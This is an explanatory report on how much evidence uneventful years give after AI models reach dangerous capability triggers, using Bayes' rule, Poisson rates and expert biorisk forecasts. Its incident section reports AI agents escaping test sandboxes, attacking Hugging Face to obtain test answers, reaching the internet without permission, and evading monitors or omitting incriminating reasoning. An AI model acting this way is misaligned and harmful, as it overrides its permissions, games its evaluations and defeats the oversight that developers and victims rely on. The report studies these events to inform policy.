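# How much evidence uneventful years provide after a dangerous AI capability becomes available

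## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

People often argue that experts were wrong to predict that a certain artificial intelligence (AI) capability would be dangerous, because models have since acquired it and nothing terrible has happened. This argument matters for policy because some proposals for governing AI would halt the training of new models once they reach a named capability. If models already have that capability and the world is much as it was before, a halt at that point looks like a mistake.

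Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* makes the argument in terms of computing power, noting that developers released models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and no "worldwide Pentagon hacks" followed. *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* applies the argument to the six-month pause in AI development that campaigners asked for in March 2023. No pause came, research sped up, and "nothing bad happened either". In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) places alarm about AI at the end of a long line of failed prophecies, including the belief after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and Hans Morgenthau's statement in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war.

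Quiet years can be evidence, and people who worried about a capability should be willing to worry less as such years go by. How much less depends on the chance that a catastrophe would have happened by now if the capability were dangerous, and the argument as it stands does not include that number.

### Capability triggers

A capability trigger is a stated AI ability whose arrival should lead to a halt or stronger safeguards. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Holden Karnofsky, 2024) calls these "tripwire capabilities" and pairs them with "if-then commitments". Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, protective measures Y must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing or even developing the model if necessary. In one of Karnofsky's examples, a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, so its developer would have to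 make sure that ordinary customers can't easily get that help from it.

Other writers prefer "red lines" or "intolerable risk thresholds". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the approach to arms control, international humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints. The most technically mature precedent it gives is the life sciences' framework for "dual-use" research, which could serve medicine or weapons.

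Triggers differ in the response they require. In *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a trigger stops all further development and deployment until effective protections exist. Companies have promised less than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on their policies for putting development on hold, and four shared the top mark of 50% while the other eight got 25% or lower. OpenAI had committed to "halt further development" at critical thresholds, but xAI had written only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

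People continue to press for firmer limits on AI. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on clear and verifiable limits by the end of 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Deciding where to set a tripwire takes judgement, and Karnofsky describes companies and governments as making educated guesses and refining them over time. One of Karnofsky's suggested criteria for a good tripwire is that the capability would add to the risks society already faces if developers deployed the model widely without protective measures. Because this criterion concerns what would happen without those measures, uneventful years in which companies applied them are not a direct test of whether a capability meets it.

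The potential damage also has to be very large. Karnofsky looked for threats with a "nontrivial likelihood" of a catastrophe that costs society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one that costs more than $10 billion. A nontrivial likelihood might be a few per cent. Someone who sets a trigger on those grounds is not predicting that a catastrophe will happen.

But people acting in good faith can easily set a trigger too low. A trigger is defined by an ability, and a good deal has to happen before that ability leads to the event people fear. Karnofsky points out that a model might pass even the hardest practical tests in a controlled setting and still not materially increase risk in the real world.

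So when models have met a trigger without incident, the right response depends on why there was no incident. If the capability was never dangerous, the trigger is too low, and it makes sense to raise it because keeping it there delays useful research and products for no benefit. If the capability is dangerous and safeguards have contained it, the lack of incidents is a reason to keep the trigger and the safeguards, since dropping them would expose people to the danger.

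One of the two possible mistakes is easier to undo than the other. A government can lift an unnecessary halt, though it cannot recover the lost time. But once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the safeguards on such a model are also easier to remove.

### Four explanations for the quiet

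In this report, a catastrophe is a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. A quiet period is the time since models met a capability trigger during which no catastrophe has occurred. The hazard rate, λ, is the expected number of catastrophes per year at a given moment, so λ = 0.01 means one per century on average. Because people could start epidemics before AI existed, we also need a background rate, which is what the hazard rate would be without the AI capability.

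The first explanation is that the threshold is low, meaning that the capability does not raise the hazard rate much. The model may give an attacker little uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with other tools such as the internet. Or it may give real help with a step that was never the hard one.

If safeguards are working, they hold down a hazard rate that the capability would otherwise raise. These safeguards can be outside the AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the screening of DNA orders as one example, and says there is little concrete evidence on how well most society-wide measures work against AI risks.

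A danger is latent if the hazard rate will rise once some missing factor appears. That factor might be cheaper laboratory equipment, a second AI skill that complements the first, or a person who wants to do harm and has the patience to learn how.

The last possibility is short exposure, in which the hazard rate has already risen and the quiet so far is unsurprising luck. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm in a quiet period, measured in years or attempts. If the capability had raised the rate from one catastrophe in a thousand years to one in fifty, that would be a terrible change, but we should still expect two quiet years.

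These explanations can be true together. Safeguards might stop most novices while a few get through, and a missing ingredient might soon make matters worse for everyone. But a calculation has to divide 100% of the probability among hypotheses that do not overlap. We can remove the overlap by restating each explanation as a claim about the hazard rate and asking three questions in a fixed order. Is the rate well above background now? If not, would it be well above background if the safeguards were removed today? If not, will it be once the missing ingredient arrives?

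| Hypothesis | Hazard rate now | Rate now without the safeguards | Rate later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short exposure | Well above background | Well above background | Anything |
| Working safeguards | Near background | Well above background | Anything |
| Latent danger | Near background | Near background | Well above background once the missing ingredient arrives |
| Low threshold | Near background | Near background | Near background |

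Every possible world now falls in exactly one row, provided that we define "well above" with a number, such as double the background rate. This classification loses some detail. For example, safeguards that stop nine attacks in ten count as short exposure if the remaining attacks are enough to raise the rate, even though the safeguards do a lot of good.

The two added rows also affect policy. If the danger is latent, there is reason to keep the trigger and watch for the missing ingredient. Short exposure is a reason to strengthen safeguards immediately, whether or not there have been incidents.

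### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard method for changing a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which set two probabilities side by side: a 20% chance against an 80% chance makes odds of 1 to 4. The rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before counting the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is under one hypothesis divided by how probable it is under the other.

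Suppose a householder thinks there is a 20% chance that a mouse lives in the kitchen, and leaves a piece of cheese on the floor overnight. If there is a mouse, it will find and gnaw the cheese on 70% of nights. In the morning the cheese is whole. The chance of that was 30% with a mouse and 100% without one, since nothing else in the house would eat the cheese. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.3, and the prior odds of 1 to 4 become 0.3 to 4. One night has lowered the probability of a mouse from 20% to about 7%.

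If the mouse is instead timid and comes out for cheese on only 10% of nights, the cheese has a 90% chance of staying whole with a mouse and a 100% chance without one. The ratio is 0.9 and the posterior odds are 0.9 to 4. The probability of a mouse falls from 20% to about 18%, so the householder learns almost nothing from the same observation.

### When an absence counts as evidence

In a passage quoted in *The Bayes Who Wasn't There*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, rejects the proverb that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He argues that "absence of evidence is always evidence of absence". The reasoning is that the probability before looking must be a weighted average of the possible probabilities after looking, so if one result would raise the probability, the other must lower it.

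The first mouse example shows this in numbers. Before morning, there was a 14% chance of finding gnawed cheese, which would have raised the probability of a mouse to 100%, and an 86% chance of finding whole cheese, which lowers it to 7%. Weighted by those chances, the two probabilities average to the original 20%. But Yudkowsky adds that not seeing an effect may be strong or very weak evidence against its cause, depending on how likely the cause was to produce that effect.

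The philosopher of science Elliott Sober examined this question in a 2009 article, using fossils as his main example. If two living species share an ancestor, intermediate forms must once have lived, but fossil hunters may find none. Their failure counts only slightly against common ancestry, because few animals leave fossils and people have searched little of the rock. Sober measures the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio and notes that other measures would need other definitions.

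An empty dig doesn't rule out intermediate animals, because they may have lived and left no trace. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people, however, would almost certainly be noticed, even if its cause remained in dispute. Quiet years still provide limited evidence about AI danger, because a real danger can easily fail to cause a catastrophe in any given year.

Some people now give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade, and Mueller complains that if the decade passes safely, the alarmists will be free to announce that they were 90 percent right. They would have a point, because a safe decade is only weak evidence against a 10% forecast. It has a 90% chance under that forecast and a 100% chance under a sceptic's forecast of zero, so the ratio is 0.9, and a person who began at even odds between the two would end with 47% on the 10% forecast. A safe decade can't count more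 strongly than this against a 10% forecast. The evidence against Morgenthau's prophecy is much stronger, because more than forty years without a nuclear war would have been very unlikely if such a war really was unavoidable and near.

Mueller's wider suspicion is still partly justified. Ten separate 10% warnings that all fail to come true have a joint likelihood ratio of 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so people who keep issuing such warnings should lose some credibility. A history of failed predictions can also lower someone's prior for the next one, but it doesn't affect how far a quiet year should then move that prior.

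A defender of the proverb could reply that science should count as evidence only what rests on probabilities that informed people agree on, and they disagree about how likely a catastrophe would be if a given capability were dangerous. This is a real difficulty, but we can repeat the calculation with a range of values for that probability and see which conclusions hold for all of them.

Even full agreement on the numbers would leave some questions open. Suppose the householder owns a cat. The cheese is equally likely to remain uneaten if there are no mice or if the cat keeps them behind the wall. The likelihood ratio between these explanations is 1, even after a hundred nights. Uneventful years likewise can't distinguish a low threshold from working safeguards if the safeguards reduce the hazard rate to the background level. To choose between the explanations, the householder needs other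 evidence, such as droppings behind the stove or the state of the cheese after a night with the cat out of the house.

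## The record since capability triggers were met

Models have met several capability triggers since the spring of 2025, and the longest of the resulting quiet periods has lasted about twenty months. The length of the others depends on whether we count from a developer's announcement that a model may have reached a dangerous level or from a demonstration that it has. Developers sometimes make the announcement before there is a demonstration, because they would rather apply safeguards too early than too late.

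### When models met the triggers

The earliest date comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in laboratory work with viruses. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the non-profit SecureBio designed the test to probe hands-on knowledge, and it stumps expert virologists even when they can search the internet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model could match a group of top virologists on the test by April 2025. Most of the experts and forecasters the institute had surveyed did not expect that until after 2030.

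On 22 May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a new model, Claude Opus 4, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. The protections are meant to stop people from getting the model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them. Its policy also requires them when it can't show that a model is far enough below the capability threshold.

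By early 2026, Anthropic's reason for applying ASL-3 protections had changed. It released Claude Opus 4.6 with these protections "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities", as Transformer reported, but was still unsure how much the model's help on tests would carry over to the real world.

In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025), OpenAI treated the new model as "High capability" in biology and chemistry. A model meets that threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that this one could, and described the decision as precautionary. More than a year later, OpenAI was still "treating" its models as High in this area, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*. The July 2025 decision came about three months after o3 matched the virologists on the test. During those months, people could use o3 without the safeguards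 that go with a High rating.

In cybersecurity, the precautionary date and the date of demonstration are much closer together. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of ability in a coming model, Astra. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

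By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met this definition. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system during expert-led tests, and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger.

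The newest trigger, set in Anthropic's safety policy, is the point at which AI assistance doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's stock market filing of 10 November 2026, in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

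METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks Anthropic's models could have crossed the threshold earlier. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already done so, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

| Trigger | Precautionary date | Time to 5 December 2026 | Date of demonstration | Time to 5 December 2026 |
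|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching expert virologists on a troubleshooting test | None | – | April 2025 | About 20 months |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections | 22 May 2025 | 18½ months | Early 2026 | About 10 months |
| OpenAI's High rating in biology and chemistry | 17 July 2025 | 16½ months | Not established by August 2026 | – |
| OpenAI's Critical rating in cybersecurity | 7 August 2026 | 4 months | 1 September 2026 | 3 months |
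| Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research | 10 November 2026 | 25 days | Disputed, perhaps by 15 July 2026 | Just under 5 months at most |

Some of these periods offered less opportunity for harm than their length suggests, because few people could use the dangerous ability or the most capable models were switched off. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. In September it also paused the training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

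### Disputes about what the tests show

The date of a trigger matters only if the test behind it measures something dangerous. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another of the highest-scoring models, describes the test as a measure of virology knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". Beam took only the 107 of 279 questions that don't require images.

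Someone who wanted to cause an epidemic would need practical skill too. Transformer cites a laboratory trial in which an AI model gave 153 novices no significant help. Most of the biosecurity experts it interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about beginners.

Such arguments are easier to settle in cybersecurity. OpenAI could test Astra on real software and watch it succeed, so the company went from "cannot rule out" to a firm rating in 25 days. Nobody can responsibly test whether a novice could start an epidemic with a model's help, so evaluators have to use safer substitutes, and people disagree about what the results prove.

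Some people think models crossed the important lines long ago. *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that existing systems have already crossed red lines that people had proposed, including help with chemical weapons, independent action online and self-replication. It complains that "capability arrives, and we get an argument about definitions after deployment". But it acknowledges that no clear public measurement shows when models began to give novices real help with biology.

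One commenter replied that chemical weapons still require controlled ingredients, specialised equipment and laboratory skill, none of which a language model can replace. Another participant answered that even small groups can afford the equipment. They were arguing about cost and practical skill. A test of a model's knowledge doesn't measure either, so a higher score would not have settled their disagreement.

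Another commenter wrote that a red line marks something people should not do, rather than an event that should not happen. A developer could then cross one without causing harm, just as a driver can run a red light without hitting anyone. On this view, a quiet period doesn't show that the developer was right to cross the line, though it may still be some evidence of how dangerous the crossing was.

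The threshold for AI research has its own problem because companies judge it partly by asking their staff. According to a commenter on the same post, when Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, it asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level worker within three months. Eleven reportedly answered no and five answered probably or yes, and Anthropic then interviewed only those five again. If the commenter is right, the company checked the answers that would have triggered stronger measures more carefully than the others.

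Bill Gates has warned that AI crossed several thresholds in 2026, including one for the capability to carry out a biological attack. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, agrees that AI crossed a line but thinks the line concerned design. A person would still need synthetic DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and "AI has not yet dissolved those barriers".

Panjabi proposes triggers closer to the physical world. One would be evidence that someone without advanced expertise had used AI to get past experimental problems that once required expert judgement. Another would be an order to a DNA supplier for a worrying sequence that an AI model had generated. Panjabi is still watching for these events, so if we adopted them as triggers, no quiet period would have begun.

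Expert opinion doesn't settle the date either. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. That figure combines people who think the danger has arrived with people who only expect it soon, and the two groups should draw different conclusions from the uneventful years so far.

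### What has happened since

No publicly known biological or chemical attack has caused mass casualties with AI's help. In October 2026 the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treated the first major attack of this kind as a future event, and made nine predictions about how it might happen. Biological attacks were also rare before AI. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history.

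In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that since December 2025 it had disrupted five cases in which people's use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. Bettelheim and Owens write that two of the cases involved research that makes dangerous viruses more potent in order to study them. Panjabi adds that one researcher was studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals, and that Anthropic banned the accounts.

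The company saw the cases as evidence that "state actors of concern" have links to serious dual-use research and routinely get around its access controls. It did not take them as a sign that an attack was near.

Computer security has been much less quiet. In July 2026 thousands of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of the closed environment where the company was testing them. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse requests on safety grounds so that it could measure the limits of their ability. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

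OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more incidents, including several cyberattacks. Kahn writes that some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and that in others the agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions similar escapes during testing at Anthropic and Meta, and 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK AI Security Institute documented in its own cyber tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models. Anthropic paused some of its training to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

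OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the July attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company slowed down because of the attack and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI then tightened its controls, but on 20 September another agent got out of its test environment and sent queries to a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI paused training again.

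OpenAI announced this second pause just after disclosing several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the incidents did not appear to expose any nonpublic information. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face attack "still the most severe event we've seen".

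Whether this period counts as uneventful depends on which event we mean. No catastrophic epidemic has occurred in the roughly twenty months since o3 matched the virologists, but one of OpenAI's models gained unauthorised internet access 19 days after the Critical rating of 1 September. Freethink was right that no "worldwide Pentagon hacks" followed the models it was referring to, but by the summer of 2026 AI agents had attacked a company and interfered with government websites.

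The event also has to match the trigger. The attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence about epidemics, because the agents used a different ability from the one people fear in biology. It is also weak evidence about what follows a Critical rating, because Astra had no part in it and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. Models that had not met the trigger caused the most severe incident OpenAI knows of, so the trigger was too high for harm of that size.

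The agents carried out the attack during testing inside OpenAI, where the safeguards on its public products were not in force. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack, and it may be right. Halting training at a lower level of ability might also have prevented it.

### How harm can go unnoticed

People can count only the incidents they find out about, and they may find out late. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to Willison (2026). It had a log of more than 17,000 events but could not tell whose agents were responsible until OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July. Hugging Face is a technology company that kept detailed records, and the developer responsible was willing to come forward. A victim with poorer records, or one facing an attacker who wanted to stay hidden, might never have learned who was responsible.

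The incidents on US government websites took longer to emerge. They happened in the summer, but OpenAI did not disclose them until 25 September, so anyone who relied on the company's disclosures in early September would have thought the summer quieter than it was. Part of the reason may be that, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, rather than monitoring every run in which models used tools.

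Transluce, an outside research firm, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Transluce also found signs of an attempt on a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. We can't yet say with confidence whether either case belongs on the list.

Better monitoring should shorten such delays, but models may become harder to monitor. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. When testers asked Astra to commit certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes got past the company's monitors. These were artificial tests, and in OpenAI's other evaluations Astra broke safety rules less often than the earlier model. Still, if models keep getting harder to monitor, a year without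 detected incidents will be weaker evidence than it was with older models.

Other facts are kept secret. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic was worried that the information could help other AI developers move faster. That worry is sensible, but the redactions leave the public unable to check the conclusions.

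In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and METR calculated from one indicator that the factor was 1.97. Readers of the public version could reasonably have concluded that the trigger was further off than it was.

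Governments also keep secrets about biological threats, and one that stopped a plot might have good reasons not to announce it. Transformer quotes Anthropic as saying it has only "a limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because it lacks access to restricted information.

Even when people know about an attack, they may be unable to show that AI contributed to it. Anthropic could examine what users had typed in its five cases of possible misuse but still found their intent hard to determine, because the same biological research can serve good or bad ends and skilled actors hide their motives. If an attacker had downloaded a model and run it privately, no company would have a record of the conversation.

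Investigators may also struggle to establish that an attack caused the deaths. In 1763 the British commander Jeffery Amherst plotted to spread smallpox among Native Americans, and about a hundred people died of the disease in the Ohio Country that year. Nobody knows how many of them were infected because of the plot rather than through other outbreaks.

Missed harm always weakens the evidence that a quiet year provides. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous capability has a 60% chance of causing one serious incident within a year, and a harmless one has no chance of doing so. If people always notice such an incident, a quiet year has a likelihood ratio of 0.4, and someone who began at even odds should end with a 29% probability that the capability is dangerous. If people notice and correctly identify only half of such incidents, the chance of an apparently quiet year if the capability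 is dangerous rises from 40% to 70%, and the same person should end at 41%.

The correction is smaller for a catastrophic epidemic, because any human-caused epidemic of that size counts, whether or not investigators can prove that AI helped. But they might mistake a human-caused epidemic for a natural one. Epidemics also take time to spread, so one started in November 2026 might not have killed 100,000 people by December.

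## How probable a quiet period is under each explanation

The 40% and 70% in the last example were invented. To replace them with real figures, we need an estimate of the hazard rate under each of the four explanations, and a standard formula that turns a hazard rate into the chance of a quiet period. The estimates are experts' judgements, and some of them differ by a factor of 200 or more.

### The chance of no event

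Suppose the hazard rate stays at λ catastrophes a year for T years. Divide this time into n equal slices, each so short that we can ignore the chance of two catastrophes in one slice. Each slice has a chance of λT/n of containing a catastrophe and a chance of 1 − λT/n of being quiet. If what happens in one slice doesn't affect the others, the chance that all of them are quiet is (1 − λT/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

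P(no catastrophe in T years) = exp(−λT)

where exp(−λT) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −λT. At 1.5 catastrophes a century, for example, λ is 0.015 and the chance of ten quiet years is exp(−0.15), or 86%.

This is the zero-event case of the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of events, given the expected number. D'Agostini (2020), in *Ratio of counts vs ratio of rates in Poisson processes*, notes that any other quantity proportional to the expected number can replace the observation time. For AI misuse, T could be the number of attempts and λ the chance that an attempt causes a catastrophe. Nobody knows how many attempts there have been, so the examples here use years.

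To compare two hypotheses, a and b, we divide one chance of a quiet period by the other:

likelihood ratio = exp(−λaT) / exp(−λbT) = exp(−(λa − λb)T)

The likelihood ratio for a quiet period depends only on the period's length and the difference between the two hazard rates. A capability that raises the rate from 0.3% to 1.5% a year makes a catastrophe five times as likely, but the difference is only 1.2 percentage points a year, so ten quiet years have a likelihood ratio of exp(−0.12), or 0.89. The ratio would be the same if the capability had raised the rate from 20% to 21.2%.

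The formula is easy to adjust for harm that goes unnoticed. If people would recognise only half of all catastrophes, we halve both rates, which also halves the difference between them.

For a given long-run average, quiet periods are more likely when events come in clusters. Righetti (2025) points out in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that terrorism tends to come in waves, such as the rise in jihadi attacks in the West from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. If catastrophes always came in pairs, an average of 1.5 a century would mean 0.75 pairs a century, and the chance of ten quiet years would be 93% instead of 86%. The simple formula therefore tends to overstate somewhat how informative a quiet period is.

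### The rule of three

We can also ask which hazard rates the quiet years rule out, without estimating a rate in advance. The probability of getting through T years without a catastrophe is exp(−λT), which equals 0.05 when λT is about 3. If the hazard rate were above 3/T, that probability would be less than 5%, so 3/T is a 95% upper bound on the rate.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave doctors this "rule of three" in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) recall in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* that the 1983 paper stressed that seeing no events does not justify concluding that there is no risk. The rule also works at other confidence levels, with a bound of about 4.6/T at 99% and about 0.7/T at 50%.

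In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication to remember the rule. For more than 30 patients, the upper bound on the risk is 3 divided by the number of patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster could still be using a technique that goes badly wrong 3% of the time.

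About 1.6 years have passed since o3 matched the expert virologists in April 2025. For that period, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/1.6, or 1.9 catastrophes a year. So the quiet alone can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that epidemics killing more than 100,000 people each would occur every seven months on average.

Nobody believes the rate is anywhere near that high, because we know a good deal about epidemics from before April 2025. The rule leaves out that knowledge. It also doesn't give a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, although D'Agostini complains that people often read confidence levels this way. To get a probability for the rate, we need a prior.

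A "flat" prior, which treats every possible rate as equally plausible, leads to a ridiculous conclusion here, though it may look cautious. D'Agostini shows that under a flat prior, the expected number of events in the next period of the same length is one more than the number already seen. After 1.6 years with no catastrophes, we would therefore expect one in the next 1.6 years. This happens because the prior gives as much weight to rates between 50 and 51 catastrophes a year as to rates between zero and one.

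*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for putting what we know into the prior, because priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice. It also recommends candid estimates over conservative ones, warning that using 95% bounds to be conservative may backfire when the numbers go into later decisions.

Suppose our prior for the hazard rate has an average of 0.3% a year, with low rates more plausible than high ones. We would have such a prior if we had started with a flat one and then observed 333 quiet years. Another 1.6 quiet years brings the total to about 335 and lowers the average from 0.3% to 0.299%. The same 1.6 years barely change our estimate here, although they left us expecting a catastrophe by mid-2028 under the flat prior.

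*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining probabilities from the rule of three compounds its pessimism. If none of five kinds of catastrophe has happened in ten years, the bound for each is 0.3 a year, and the five bounds add up to 1.5 a year. But ten years without any of the five gives a bound of only 0.3 a year for all of them together. Adding up bounds for separate AI risks overstates the bound on the total in the same way.

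### Where the hazard rates come from

Estimates for epidemics come mainly from two sources, a survey and a model. The survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). Its participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 59% of whom reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records.

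The researchers asked every participant for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how their answers would change in thirteen scenarios in which AI models had reached various levels of ability by early 2026.

The median expert's estimate was 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

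In a related scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies had measures against "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. The experts therefore thought safeguards could remove almost all of the added risk. But the 0.4% applies only to a world with compulsory screening, and would be too low if some suppliers didn't check.

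The 1.5% may be too high for the months just after April 2025. It is a forecast for 2028, about two years after AI passes the test in the scenario. An expert could reasonably expect that by 2028 models will be much more capable and criminals will have had more time to learn how to use them. If so, the hazard rate in those earlier months was below 1.5%, and the quiet is even less surprising.

Forecasters also disagree a lot, which a median doesn't show. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a similar question about 2028, counting outbreaks that cost $1 trillion as well as those that killed 100,000 people. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more.

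The forecasters answered again after learning the result of the eight-week laboratory trial, in which AI gave novices no significant help. Among the 65 who took part both times, the median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not explain the whole drop. Still, under the prior worth 333 quiet years, it would take another 167 quiet years to lower the average rate by as much, so a short experiment can be far more informative than waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens.

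Righetti estimates the risk from "lone wolves", meaning individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. The model multiplies the number of people at different levels of training by the share who could make a virus, the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles to an attack, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack starts an epidemic. The last input is the number of deaths if an epidemic starts.

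Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could make an influenza virus without AI's help, and that the chance of an epidemic is 0.15% a year (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%). Righetti then supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make one from 1% to 11%, and helps them draw up satisfactory plans for an attack. Under those assumptions, the number of capable people rises to 981,000 and the chance of an epidemic to 1.0% a year (90% range 0.15% to 13%).

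The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are not specialists. Righetti thinks people with doctorates in laboratory biology are more likely than others to attempt such an attack, though very few of them would. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and Righetti puts the cost of the increase at about $100 billion a year.

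The number of people who would try is especially hard to estimate. Righetti looked at ricin, a poison that a few people have tried to use as a weapon. Public records show about eight incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some of the specialists Righetti consulted felt strongly that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it.

Righetti asked six experts and five forecasters to check the work by making their own estimates. Their medians were slightly lower than Righetti's, at 0.1% a year without AI's help and 0.6% with it (range 0.1% to 3.3%). They had first read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which may have brought their estimates closer to Righetti's. Even so, some of their ranges did not overlap.

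The survey and the model give similar answers, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. Righetti helped write the survey study and used some of its data in the model, and the five forecasters who checked the model had taken part in the survey. The two also measure different things. Righetti counts any epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, which should make the model's figure higher than the survey's. But the model leaves out governments, larger groups and laboratory accidents, which should make its figure lower.

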